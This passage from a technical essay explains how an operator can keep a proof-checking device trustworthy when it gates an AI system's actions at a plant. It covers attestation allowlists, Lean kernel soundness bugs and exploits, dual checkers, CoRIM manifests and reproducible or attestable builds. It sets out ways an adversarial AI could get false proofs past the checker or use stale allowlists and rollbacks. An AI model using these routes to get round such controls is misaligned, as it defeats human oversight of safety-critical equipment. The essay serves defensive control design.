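A software change can make a sealed key permanently inaccessible. The TPM does not release a key sealed to C1's register value when the device runs C3, even if the verifier adds C3 to its allowlist. The key is recoverable only if the device can return to its former state or somebody has another copy.

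This can happen to ordinary computer users. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, can seal a disk's key to the state of the computer's startup. If that state changes, BitLocker asks for a 48-digit recovery key instead of unlocking the disk automatically. In July 2024, Microsoft confirmed that its latest Windows security update could leave some computers at the recovery screen after a restart. Affected users could still open their disks with the recovery key, but those without it lost access. Microsoft fixed the fault in the August update.

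An administrator can reseal the key before updating. While the old software is running and the key is available, the device calculates the register value that the new software will produce and seals a copy of the key to that value. This works if the calculation includes everything that will change. If the same restart also applies a firmware update that the calculation left out, neither copy will open.

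Resealing also relies on the old software. An attacker who has taken over C2 can copy the key while it is unsealed, or seal it to a malicious program instead of C3. If the key only signs permissions, the plant can avoid both problems by giving C3 a new key. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* suggests this kind of arrangement, in which a new instance receives its key only after passing attestation. The controller would then stop accepting the old key. But a new key cannot decrypt old data, so if the device also stores encrypted records, the operator needs a backup of the key that protects them.

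### Fleets under one operator

Supporters of exact lists can reply that most of these failures come from poor coordination. The exception that Haldar and colleagues make for cash machines could extend to any company that controls both its devices and its verifier. Such a company can choose the devices' software and approve it in advance.

Peters and Almasi (2021) report that IBM's cloud uses Keylime to check the firmware and operating-system components that start its hardware. A machine must pass before it can run any customer's work, and the checks continue during normal operation. They cover only the components beneath that work, so IBM does not need to predict what customers will run. This example shows that attestation can be a routine part of running a large fleet, but not that a list of approved hashes could keep up with every program on every machine.

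For the plant, an update from C2 to C3 could go as follows:

1. The operator's staff evaluate C3, compile it and compute its hash.
2. They test it with the firmware, kernel, library and data files that the device will use, and back up any key that the plant cannot replace.
3. They add C3's hash to the allowlist, and reseal any key that C3 will need.
4. The device stops issuing permissions, installs C3 and restarts.
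5. The verifier checks the new evidence, and the controller starts accepting permissions under a new signing key.
6. The operator deletes C1 and C2 from the allowlist and discards unused permissions from the old key.

A single device needs both versions on the list only while it restarts. If 500 devices update over two weeks, a shared list would accept C2 for the whole two weeks, even from devices that had already moved to C3. The operator could instead keep a separate list for each device and delete C2 from it as soon as that device has updated. A device that was switched off during the rollout will still be running C2 when it comes back on and will fail attestation, so it needs a way to download C3 before it is allowed to do anything else.

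All this requires the operator to control every source of change. The operator has to turn off outside automatic updates, including those for firmware and libraries, and a technician cannot install an emergency patch without telling whoever maintains the list. Even if the operator owns all the machines, one forgotten updater can still replace a measured file.

The operator also cannot control when somebody finds a bug. Suppose the staff need 30 days to evaluate a release of the checker, C3, and on the third day the developers announce that every earlier version can accept a false proof. With good coordination, the device will not install C3 by accident, and C3's hash can reach the verifier within minutes. But the operator still has to choose between running C2 with a known hole, approving C3 before the evaluation is finished, and stopping the AI system from acting for the remaining 27 days.

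## How often do proof checkers change, and which changes matter?

How often the operator faces that choice depends on the checker. Three widely used proof assistants, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (called Coq until 2025), change at very different rates.

### Releases in the past year

Lean changes fastest. *The State of Lean*, by Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), reports 12 releases in 2025, and the pace has hardly slowed. Version 4.26.0 came out on 13 December 2025, according to Lean's release notes (2025), and people were using 4.36.0 by early December 2026. The numbering implies eleven regular releases in that year, and there were at least four smaller ones (4.32.1, 4.32.2, 4.33.1 and 4.34.1). A regular release typically contains 100 to 300 changes.

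Isabelle2025-1 came out in December 2025, and Isabelle2025-2 replaced it in January 2026. Wenzel (2026), in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1*, attributes the replacement to confusion over options in the build tool. Sketis' *Plan for Isabelle2026 (October 2026)* (2025) scheduled the next release for 19 October 2026, which would be the third within a year.

Rocq usually has about two feature releases a year, and the manual on its website has reached version 9.3. Rocq's changelogs usually list changes to the kernel, the part that checks whether a proof is valid.

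### The kernel and the whole installation

Most changes in a release cannot affect which proofs the checker accepts. For example, Lean 4.34.0 added redirect support to an HTTP client. According to the Isabelle announcement, the January replacement fixed a Stop button that had not worked since 2022. If the plant's device measures the whole installation, each of these changes produces a new hash that someone has to approve.

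The operator can avoid most of this by running the kernel as a separate program and leaving the rest off the device. Lean provides such a program, called leanchecker. Rocq's kernel is one of more than 25 libraries in a single package, according to OCaml's *rocq-runtime*. The hash of a separate kernel changes only if someone edits its source code, rebuilds it with a different compiler, or changes the libraries compiled into it.

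The kernel's hash can change often even if few of Lean's changes affect the kernel, because a single kernel change is enough to alter it. The notes for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August 2026, list only 12 of 208 changes as kernel fixes or hardening (Lean, 2026). But at least four Lean releases changed the kernel between 22 July and 14 September, so attesting the kernel alone would have saved the operator very little work in those eight weeks.

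Most of those changes repaired soundness bugs or made new ones less likely. More changes are coming, because Lean's developers are renovating the kernel and trying simpler designs. According to *All posts by Makarius* (Makarius, 2026), the Isabelle2026 release candidates contain only "minor" improvements to kernel integrity. So a kernel can be fairly stable for years and then change every few weeks once people start attacking it.

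### Soundness bugs found in 2026

On 4 January, in the first attack of the year, Hanson (2026, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*) gave Lean's kernel a malformed natural number and derived Fermat's Last Theorem from it in a few lines. The next known bug was in how Lean handled "opaque" definitions, whose contents the kernel hides from later proofs. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean released a fix on 22 July.

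Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has found an exception.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains the bug. Lean lets users define new data types, which can take other types as parameters. When one such definition occurs inside another, the kernel builds an auxiliary type to handle it. If a parameter didn't appear in any of the data fields, it dropped out of the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked it. Kumar's proof, written with AI assistance, put a malformed expression in such a parameter.

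On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of False, a statement that is never true. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report and released it the same day.

Outside databases were slower. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026) dates the bug's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to 20 August. An operator who waited for that entry would have relied for another 23 days on a kernel with a published exploit. The databases can also be inexact. For Hulin's bug, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72711* lists 4.32.2 as the repaired version, whereas Lean's notes list 4.32.1.

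The Collatz bug was also old. VulnCheck's advisory, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected. An operator could not have avoided the bug by going back to an earlier approved version, just as the plant gains nothing by going back from C2 to C1.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with the company's internal models and found several more bugs, which Lean 4.33.0 and 4.34.0 fixed. AI systems therefore helped find most of the summer's known kernel bugs, and the plant's checker has to withstand attacks by such systems.

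Rocq has a longer public record. The list of critical bugs in Coq 8.20, from 2024, goes back to version 8.0. It includes bugs that the developers had not yet fixed, such as a buffer overflow on large records and memory corruption from malformed terms that unsafe proof tools can produce. Several of the older bugs concerned the guard condition, which checks that recursive definitions terminate. If the checker accepts a definition that calls itself forever, that definition can serve as a proof of any statement, even a false one, so an error in the guard condition can make the whole system unsound.

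Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, as its co-creator Lawrence Paulson acknowledges in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). The number of bugs found in 2026 is a poor basis for ranking the three systems, because a specialist with unreleased OpenAI models spent part of the summer attacking Lean, and nobody is known to have searched the other two as hard.

### What else decides whether a proof is accepted

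Even a kernel with no bugs confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI published in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not state the paper's main result, according to a passage of the same post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), though OpenAI had not said that this code did.

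A statement can also look right but mean something else. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) altered Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The altered version replaces an exact equation with subtraction of natural numbers, which in Lean stops at zero, so that 6 − 20 = 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy it for every even number from 6 up. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true.

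In the plant, where the device itself writes the statement, the danger is that an engineer made this kind of mistake when formalising the safety rules. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that no algorithm can reliably translate ordinary mathematical prose into formal statements with the same meaning. If they are right about mathematics papers, translating a plant's safety manual is unlikely to be easier, so a person has to read the formal rules.

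The permitted axioms also matter, because the axioms a proof depends on can change even when nobody edits the proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem about even numbers as an example. Lean 4.35.0 reports that the proof depends on two standard axioms. Lean 4.36.0 reports a third, the axiom of choice, because an automatic search now picks a different supporting lemma from the library. A device that permits only the first two axioms would accept the theorem before the update and reject it afterwards.

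The proof's file format can also lead a checker into error. An exported Lean proof includes rules for computing with each data type, which the checker should derive independently and compare with the file. Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* contains a deliberately wrong rule for the natural numbers. A checker that compares the file's rules with themselves, instead of with rules it derived, will find a match and accept a proof of False.

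Finally, the kernel depends on the compiler that built it and on the runtime, the supporting code that manages its memory and large numbers. Lean 4.34.0 fixed a 32-bit counter in the runtime that could overflow on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. An attacker could use the overflow to corrupt memory and obtain a proof of False. The same release requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer for large-number arithmetic, because older versions have bugs that can make Lean unsound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug outside the kernel's logic, in a function for cutting up strings, that made Lean display check marks next to a nonsensical proof.

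Settings can change whether a proof is accepted even when every program stays the same. Until version 4.33.0, the memory available for the call stack limited the depth of reasoning that Lean's kernel could handle, so one machine could reject a proof that another accepted. Version 4.34.0 limits each number the kernel computes to 128 megabytes, and an environment variable can raise that limit. The plant's device needs to keep such settings constant and include them in its measurements.

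### Checking an exported proof

The simplest way to keep the attested part small is to do most of the work elsewhere. A Lean user writes a proof in a convenient language, with commands such as "simplify this". Lean expands those commands into a complete low-level proof, which an export tool can write to a file. A separate checker then reads the file and tests each step.

In the plant's case, the AI system can therefore run Lean on its own machine and send the device only the exported file. It can update Lean every month without affecting the device, as long as the checker can still read the export format. The device doesn't have to run the parser, the search tools or any code supplied by the AI system.

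This already rules out some attacks. Hulin's bug needed a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator, which works from exported files and is the tool Lean's developers recommend for possibly dishonest proofs. The Collatz bug did get through comparator, because the malformed expression was still in the exported file.

Paulson thinks storing complete proofs wastes memory. Isabelle follows an older design in which the programming language ensures that only the kernel's functions can create a theorem, so nobody needs to keep the proof. This works well when one person runs the whole system. The plant, however, would have to run the AI system's proof script on the device, in the same process as the kernel, and rely on the programming language to keep them apart. De Moura considers isolation one of the main advantages of complete proofs, and that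 seems right when the proofs come from an adversary.

### Independent and verified checkers

The official Lean kernel is several thousand lines of C++, far more than a Metamath checker needs. Lean's logic has many more built-in features, and several of the summer's bugs were in the code for data types. Other developers have written their own checkers for Lean's logic. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that version 4.35.0 includes four of these checkers and a command that runs a proof through all of them.

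| Checker | Written in | What its developers have proved | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official Lean kernel | C++ | Nothing | The whole program |
| nanoda | Rust | Nothing | The whole program |
| lean4lean | Lean | Part of a correctness proof, still unfinished in October 2026 | The unproved part, and Lean's compiler and runtime |
| con-leche | Lean | That it never accepts a proof of False, if a certain set theory is consistent | Lean's compiler and runtime |
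| con-ron | Rust | That it follows con-leche's checking algorithm | The Rust compiler and the tool used for the proof |
| Candle (checks a different logic) | CakeML | Soundness down to the machine code | The processor and the prover that checked the proof |

Con-leche's proof shows that every collection of definitions and theorems the checker accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a mathematical structure in which all of them hold. False does not hold in any structure, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. This rules out programming mistakes of the kind behind the Collatz bug. The checker also executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

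Anthropic's Claude models wrote both con-leche and its proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the organisation that develops Lean. Tegmark and Omohundro's rule would forbid this, because it lets AI write code and proofs but not the proof checker. The case for allowing it is that a person can read the short statement of what con-leche guarantees, and Lean's official kernel has checked the proof. However, the official kernel has had bugs too.

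The proof also doesn't cover the compiler. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the original algorithm. The two programs use different compilers and runtimes, so a compiler bug is unlikely to affect both in the same way.

Candle is a version of HOL Light, a proof assistant with a kernel of only about 400 lines. Candle's developers wrote it in CakeML, a language whose compiler has been proved correct, so their soundness theorem covers the machine code that runs. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that Kumar, one of those developers, published the Collatz "disproof" while launching a company that uses Candle. Kumar therefore had a commercial reason to publicise Lean's bug, though the bug was real.

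Metamath Zero takes a similar approach with an even simpler logic. Mario Carneiro, who also wrote lean4lean, designed it so that its checker would be small enough to prove correct down to the machine code of an ordinary processor. That proof was still a goal when he published the design in 2020.

If the plant used Candle or Metamath Zero, the AI system would have to write its proofs in that checker's logic. This is a drawback because most recent work on AI and formal proof uses Lean, which also has the largest libraries. It may not matter much if the plant's safety rules need only simple arithmetic and logic.

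### Requiring two checkers to agree

The device could also require two independent checkers to accept the proof before it issues a permission. Paulson doubts that this helps, and as of 30 July knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the main kernel missed. Nanoda, an independent checker, had also wrongly accepted Kumar's proof.

Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the kernel mistakes in Selsam's first batch. The summer's record for bugs that a hostile proof could exploit looks like this:

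| Repaired in | Fault in the official kernel or its runtime | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.2 | Some parameters of nested data types went unchecked | An old version accepted the false proof, but a current one did not have the necessary bug |
| 4.33.0 | The kernel failed to recognise some types as possible propositions | Caught |
| 4.34.0 | Whether two expressions counted as equal depended on earlier queries | Caught |
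| 4.34.0 | The kernel skipped a safeguard when it could not classify an expression | Not caught |
| 4.34.0 | A memory counter could overflow | Unaffected, because nanoda does not use Lean's runtime |

Kumar's proof got past both checkers by exploiting two unrelated bugs. The official kernel did not check the malformed expression. Nanoda checked it but did not verify a type name inside it, so accepted it. Chris Bailey, nanoda's developer, had fixed the nanoda bug about a week before anyone reported the kernel bug. A device still waiting for somebody to approve the new hash would have accepted the proof, which the latest nanoda would have rejected.

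The fourth row of the table is more worrying, because both checkers contained the same bug and one trick was enough to fool both. Suppose each checker has a 10% chance of containing an exploitable bug. If the bugs were independent, the chance that both have one would be 1%. If nanoda shares one in five of the official kernel's bugs, as in this very small sample, the chance is at least 2%. Copying code makes shared bugs more likely. Lean4lean's treatment of data types is a port of the official kernel's, and it had the Collatz bug too.

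A second checker also gives the operator more time. In the earlier example, the staff needed 27 more days to evaluate the repair. If the device runs an approved second checker that rejects the known exploit, the AI system can keep working while the staff finish. The operator must first confirm that the second checker lacks the bug, and an attacker may still find another way past that checker.

Requiring both checkers to agree lets either one block a valid proof and adds a second program to track on the allowlist. It still makes sense for the plant, because a needless delay usually does less harm than a wrongly opened valve.

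### Harmless, breaking and soundness updates

Some updates to the checker, like the repair of Isabelle's Stop button, are harmless because they don't change which proofs it accepts. After such an update, the operator can keep the old hash on the allowlist for as long as anyone needs it.

A breaking update makes the checker reject valid proofs that it used to accept. Lean 4.33.0 changed the default for how hard Lean tries to recognise two types as equal, and some old proof scripts stopped working. Artificial Wasteland reports that two of its 26 Lean files no longer compiled under a later version, although six kernels accepted all 26 proofs. The old checker is still safe, so the operator can keep both versions approved while the AI system adapts. A device that reads exported proofs avoids most of these failures, because they usually occur in the tools that produce the proof.

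A soundness update makes the checker reject false proofs that it used to accept. Of these updates, only this one requires the operator to withdraw the old hashes, here those of C1 and C2, and the withdrawal must reach every verifier. Fixing a memory bug that lets a proof file alter the running checker also counts as a soundness update, because such a bug can make the checker accept false proofs too.

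A single release can mix all of these. Lean 4.33.0 contained the change that broke proof scripts, several soundness repairs and a long list of editor improvements. The point release 4.32.2 contained only the repair for the Collatz bug, so operators had much less to evaluate. The notes for 4.33.0 also record whether each soundness bug affects people who use comparator, and only two of the five confirmed bugs did. An operator whose device works from exports could in principle keep its old hash when the other three were found, but would have to be confident that the developers had thought of every way to trigger each bug.

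A kernel change can also be risky even if its purpose is harmless. The equality bug in the table came from a cache, which a kernel needs only for speed. A device owner who approves such changes without review may approve another soundness bug.

### Rechecking old proofs

Withdrawing C2 stops the device from accepting more false proofs, but it may have accepted some already. To find out, the operator needs a record of each permission that includes the statement, the exported proof and the hash of the checker that accepted the proof. After C3 arrives, staff can select the permissions that C1 or C2 issued and run their proofs through C3.

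Rechecking the proofs need not take long. Con-leche checks Mathlib's roughly 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads, or 25,000 lines a second. If the plant's device accepts 200 proofs a day, each as much work to check as 10,000 lines of Mathlib, a year's proofs would be equivalent to 730 million lines. Rechecking them at the same speed would take about eight hours. De Moura warns that the present method does not scale to the largest developments, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines, but a proof about one valve should be far smaller.

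If C3 rejects an old proof, the AI system may have exploited the bug, and the staff should investigate. The rejection may also be innocent, for example if C3 has a stricter limit on the size of numbers or no longer reads the old export format. A second checker can help tell these cases apart, and the staff can also ask the AI system for a new proof of the same statement.

Rechecking a proof can't undo an action already taken, such as opening a valve, although the operator may still be able to inspect the affected equipment. Rechecking matters more for theorems that remain in use. If the device keeps a library of proved facts about the plant for new proofs to cite, one false entry can make every later proof worthless. The operator then has to remove that entry and recheck everything that depends on it.

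The verified checkers depend on old proofs in the same way. The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. If somebody finds another soundness bug in that kernel, the developers will have to recheck con-leche's proof before the plant can keep relying on it.

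## How are approved values published, updated and withdrawn?

A repaired checker protects the plant only once the verifier accepts its hash and has stopped accepting the faulty ones. For C3, this takes seven steps:

1. Build: the developers compile C3's source code into the file that devices will run.
2. Measure: they hash that file in the same way as the device will.
3. Sign: they put the hash in a manifest, a document that also names the product and version, and sign it.
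4. Publish: they put the manifest where verifiers can download it.
5. Fetch: the operator's verifier downloads the manifest and checks its signature and dates.
6. Compare: when the device sends a quote, the verifier looks up the reported hash among the values it accepts.
7. Withdraw: when somebody finds a serious fault in C3, the developers or the operator revoke the value.

One release may need several values. SEV-SNP's launch digest covers the starting state of every virtual processor, so the same software gives different digests on machines with four and eight virtual processors. If the operator runs C3 on SEV-SNP machines of three sizes and also on TDX, the manifest needs at least four values for C3.

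### Manifest formats

If developers published hashes in plain text files, every verifier would need separate code for each developer's file. The IETF is working on a common format called CoRIM, described in *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026). A CoRIM is a container, usually signed, that holds "tags". One kind of tag describes a module, such as firmware or a program, and gives its reference values. Another kind, a tag list, specifies which of the other tags the verifier should use.

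CoRIM is not yet a standard. Draft 12, dated 1 November 2026, is in working group last call, the round of comments before the group sends a document on for approval. Fioccola (2026) raised only minor concerns in an operations review of an earlier draft, but the format can still change.

The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that specifies the TPM, published the Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) format in 2020. For PCs, a RIM consists of a signed file that identifies the product and contains the hashes of one or more supporting files. A supporting file typically holds the measurement log that a correctly assembled PC produces when it starts, so a verifier can compare it, entry by entry, with the log from a customer's PC. This format suits firmware that ships with a machine. CoRIM is meant for a wider range of devices and suppliers.

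For the plant, the two documents could look like this, in simplified notation and with shortened hashes:

```
Manifest: checker-releases-3
Signed by: the checker's developers
Valid: 13 July 2027 to 13 January 2028
  Tag C1   SHA-256 9c41...e07a   if matched: security version 1
  Tag C2   SHA-256 2be8...51d3   if matched: security version 1
  Tag C3   SHA-256 f706...8a9c   if matched: security version 2

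Tag list: plant-approved-29
Signed by: the plant's operator
Valid: 15 July 2027 to 22 July 2027
  Activate: C3
```

The security version number is a counter that developers raise when a release fixes a security fault. C2 only added features, so it has the same number as C1. The device reports a hash but not this number, so the developers supply it in a conditional endorsement, a statement that the verifier adds to its records if the hash matches.

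The developers' manifest still describes C1 and C2, because those hashes belong to those releases. The operator's tag list determines which of them the plant accepts. A CoRIM verifier can require tag lists and discard every tag that no list has activated. The operator can also make the verifier ignore a list from the developers unless a party the operator trusts has activated the same tags, so the developers cannot introduce a C4 at the plant on their own.

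The verifier activates either all of the operator's list or none of it. If the list names the new checker, C3, and a new version of the library that C3 needs, but the verifier has not received the library's tag, it rejects the whole list. Otherwise, the verifier could accept C3 but not the library.

The verifier also records who vouches for each claim. At first, C3's hash is only the device's claim about itself. If the hash matches a reference value, the verifier records it again, this time with the developers vouching for it. The operator's policy can require, for example, a hash vouched for by the developers and a security version of at least 2. The policy has to state both conditions, because a minimum version in one record does not invalidate an old hash in another.

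Withdrawal is easy to get wrong for a similar reason. By default, the verifier uses every tag list that is still within its validity period. Suppose last week's list activated C1 and C2 and is valid until 19 July. If the operator publishes a new list that names only C3, all three releases will pass until 19 July. To prevent this, the operator has to revoke the old list as well, or configure the verifier to use only the newest one. CoRIM also lets one tag replace another, but according to the draft, this is meant for correcting mistakes such as a wrong hash.

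### Dates for C1, C2 and C3

Suppose the operator has the same device at several sites, and the three releases follow this calendar in 2027:

| Release | Published | Approved by the operator | Withdrawn | Time on the allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 11 January | 1 February | 13 July | 162 days |
| C2 | 3 May | 24 May | 13 July | 50 days |
| C3 | 13 July | 15 July | Still approved | |

The staff spend three weeks evaluating C1 and another three evaluating C2. From 24 May, both are on the allowlist, and each site can update when convenient. C1 has no known fault, so this overlap does no obvious harm.

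On 13 July, the developers announce the soundness bug and publish C3, which contains only the repair. The same day, the operator revokes the tag list that activates C1 and C2. The staff need two days to evaluate the repair, during which the devices issue no permissions. Because C3 repairs a soundness bug, it never overlaps with its predecessors.

The withdrawal takes effect only when it reaches the verifier and the controller. Suppose the developers announce the bug at 9:00, the operator signs the revocation at 10:00, the verifier checks for changes every hour, and the controller relies on each attestation result for 15 minutes. In the worst case, the controller will accept a permission from C2 until 11:15:

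1 hour to decide + 1 hour to fetch + 15 minutes for the last result = 2 hours 15 minutes

An attacker who controls the network can make this much longer by blocking the download, so that the verifier keeps using what it already has until that expires. The attacker can't forge a revocation or a manifest. If the operator issues a new tag list every week and the current one expires on 19 July, the verifier stops accepting C2 after six days. If the list had been valid until the end of the year, C2 could have passed for 171 days.

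Short validity periods also make attestation more vulnerable to outages. If the operator's signing service is down for more than a week, every device fails attestation, even though nothing is wrong with the checker. A sensible period depends on how quickly the operator can restore that service and how much damage a faulty checker could do before the period ends.

### Checking a value against the source code

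A signed manifest shows who published a hash, but not whether the hashed file was built from the source code that reviewers read. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders broke into the company's build server and added code to its updates without changing the source repository. The company would have signed the hash of the altered file in good faith.

The operator can detect this kind of attack by rebuilding the program, if the build is reproducible. According to *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026), rebuilding requires access to all the build tools, an environment that always gives the same result, and about as much computing power as the original build. Trail of Bits' *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* (2024) comes with a worked example of a reproducible build, meant for users who want to audit an SGX program but don't trust its author.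 The example uses Nix, a package manager that fixes the exact version of every tool and library.

Making software builds reproducible can take a lot of work. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) reports that Debian, a large Linux distribution, needed 12 years to produce its first fully reproducible system image. The share of packages that could not be reproduced fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release. The remaining packages are probably the hardest to fix. Some build steps, such as creating a digital signature, are random by design, so a firmware image that contains a freshly signed bootloader will differ with every build.

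Hugenroth and colleagues propose attestable builds for such cases. A public machine image starts inside a TEE and downloads the source code. A small recording program hashes the source, the build runs in a sandbox, and the program then hashes the finished file. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement of the machine image and both hashes. A verifier can check this statement without compiling anything.

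The sandbox is needed because a build runs code supplied by the project. The TEE protects the recorder from the cloud provider, but a malicious build script runs inside the TEE and could try to change what the recorder records.

In their tests, this added 42 seconds at the start and made the build itself about 14% longer, or up to 68% with stronger sandboxes. A ten-minute build would therefore take about 12 minutes, or up to 17.5 minutes with the strongest sandboxes. This delay seems small for a program that the operator installs a few times a year. The prototype compiled the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and some of the Debian packages that had not built reproducibly.

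*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes an open-source tool of this kind from Confidential.ai. Kettle hashes the source commit, every dependency and the build tools, and combines these hashes into a single value. After the build, it writes a provenance document with this value and the hash of each finished file. It puts the document's hash into the free field of the hardware's attestation report, so there is no separate signing key for an intruder to steal.

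To check a copy of C3 built this way, the plant's verifier would confirm that:

- the report has a valid signature from genuine hardware;
- the report's measurement belongs to an approved release of Kettle;
- the provenance document has the hash given in the report;
- the document names the source commit that the operator's staff examined;
- the document gives the same hash for the finished checker as the device's quote.

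The operator can then approve a source commit and accept any genuine build of it. The verifier still needs an allowlist, but for Kettle releases. Each entry is a set of measurements for one release, with the hardware platform and any firmware level it requires. To obtain those measurements without trusting Confidential.ai, the operator has to rebuild Kettle's machine image, which is reproducible for this purpose. Attestable builds therefore still depend on reproducibility, but only for the builder.

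Kettle does not yet have the inner sandbox that Hugenroth and colleagues consider necessary, and Arko and Asad give no measurements of its speed. Arko and Asad point out that a backdoor in the source code ends up in the finished program, though the commit that introduced it is accurately recorded. A backdoor in the compiler is harder to notice. Imamura warns that a malicious compiler defeats the scheme even if the hardware has measured that compiler correctly.

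| Method | Who has to rebuild the program | What the verifier trusts about the build | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator compiles it | The operator, for every release | Its own machine and compiler | Needs the source code |
| Reproducible build | At least one independent party, for every release | That party's machine and compiler | Every dependency has to give identical results |
| Attestable build | Nobody, apart from the builder's own image | The TEE's manufacturer, the builder and the compiler | Attacks on the TEE |

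Hugenroth and colleagues also suggest combining the last two by running a reproducible build in TEEs from two manufacturers and checking that both give the same file, so that an attacker has to defeat both TEEs. Another approach, zero-knowledge compilation, replaces the hardware's signature with a cryptographic proof from the builder that a particular compiler turned a particular source program into the binary.

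If the checker is a small open-source kernel, the operators can compile it themselves. Attestable builds are more useful for the proprietary programs around it, whose source code the developers won't release. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) adds a signed list of a program's components to the build evidence. This list would help operators check whether a newly discovered library bug affects those programs.

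### Public logs of approved values

Even if the operator checks every step, the developers could sign one manifest for the public and another for a single customer. This is harder to hide with a transparency log, a public list where anyone can see new entries and nobody can remove one unnoticed. The verifier accepts a manifest only if it comes with proof that the log contains it.

The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the root. For a log of about a million entries, the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's. Observers also need to compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest operator could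 keep two logs and show each to different people.

*Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (2023), by Antoine Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues at Microsoft, applies this idea to programs that run in TEEs. Providers register their code in a public ledger, and clients accept only registered code. Clients don't have to inspect each update before using the service, because a provider that registers a malicious version leaves permanent evidence for auditors. That prospect strongly deters a company with a reputation to lose, but it helps the plant less, because auditors may find the entry only after the valve has opened.

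A log also helps with investigations. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes a design in which Keylime keeps old quotes and records the signatures of its policies in Rekor, a public log. Nobody can then rewrite the policy that applied on a given day without being detected. The operator can recheck the old quotes against the policy of that time or a later one. After 13 July, for instance, the operator could recheck the year's quotes against an allowlist that excludes C1 and C2 to find every period in which a site ran a faulty checker.

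Someone who wanted to hide such a period could not edit the quotes, because a TPM signed each one. Replacing them with copies of other quotes would leave repeated nonces and out-of-order clock values. But the design still depends on Keylime's registrar to record correctly which attestation key belongs to which TPM. When Red Hat described this design, developers were still building it and planned to offer it first as an experimental option.

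### Accepting a signer instead of a hash

The operator could avoid most updates to the allowlist by using a looser rule that accepts any program key K has signed for product p with a security version number of at least v. With v set to 1, the rule accepts C1, C2 and C3. Raising v to 2 leaves only C3. A later release that adds features but keeps security version 2 will pass immediately, without the failed checks that a stale allowlist causes.

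The security version number works better than the ordinary version number for setting a minimum. Suppose the developers publish a test version of release 5.0, then discover a bug and fix it in release 4.9.1. A rule that requires at least 4.9.1 would accept the faulty test version of 5.0. If the test version has security version 1 and the fixed release has security version 2, a rule that requires at least security version 2 would reject the test version and accept the fixed release.

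SGX lets a verifier approve a program by its exact hash or by its signer, product number and security version number. The developer signs a structure that contains the program's hash and both numbers. When the program loads, the processor checks the signature and the hash, then records the hash of the developer's public key as the signer identity. The attestation report includes all of these values.

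If the verifier checks only the signer, any other SGX program from the same developer will pass, so it has to check the product number too. It also has to refuse programs in debug mode, because the machine's owner can read and change their memory.

SGX can also seal data to the signer. Any program with the same signer and product number can obtain the sealing key for its own security version or a lower one. C3 can therefore open data that C2 sealed, so the update needs no resealing. Because C2 cannot open data that C3 sealed, an attacker who rolls back to C2 gains no access to newer secrets.

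TPM 2.0 offers something similar through the command PolicyAuthorize. Sealing a key to C2's exact register value locks out C3, as with BitLocker's disk keys. With PolicyAuthorize, the owner instead seals the key to a value P that depends only on a public key K and a label r:

P = H(H(0 || c || K) || r)

Here c is the command's code number, and the TPM uses a hash of the public key for K. When the checker's developers release C3, whoever holds K's private half signs the digest of a policy requiring C3's register value. To unseal the key, the device does the following:

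1. It asks the TPM to check the register, which gives the policy digest for C3 if C3 is running.
2. It presents the signature on that digest.
3. The TPM confirms that the digest and the signature match, then replaces the digest with P.
4. The TPM compares P with the value attached to the sealed key and releases the key.

The next release needs only a new signature, which the owner can prepare on another machine before the update. The old software does not have to handle the unsealed key. But the signature for C2 stays valid forever, so PolicyAuthorize alone does not enforce a minimum version.

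The owner can make signed policies revocable by tying them to a counter in the TPM that can only go up. In simplified form, the policy for C2 also requires that the counter be at most 1, and the policy for C3 that it be at most 2. Once the device raises the counter to 2, the TPM rejects C2's policy, even with the genuine signature.

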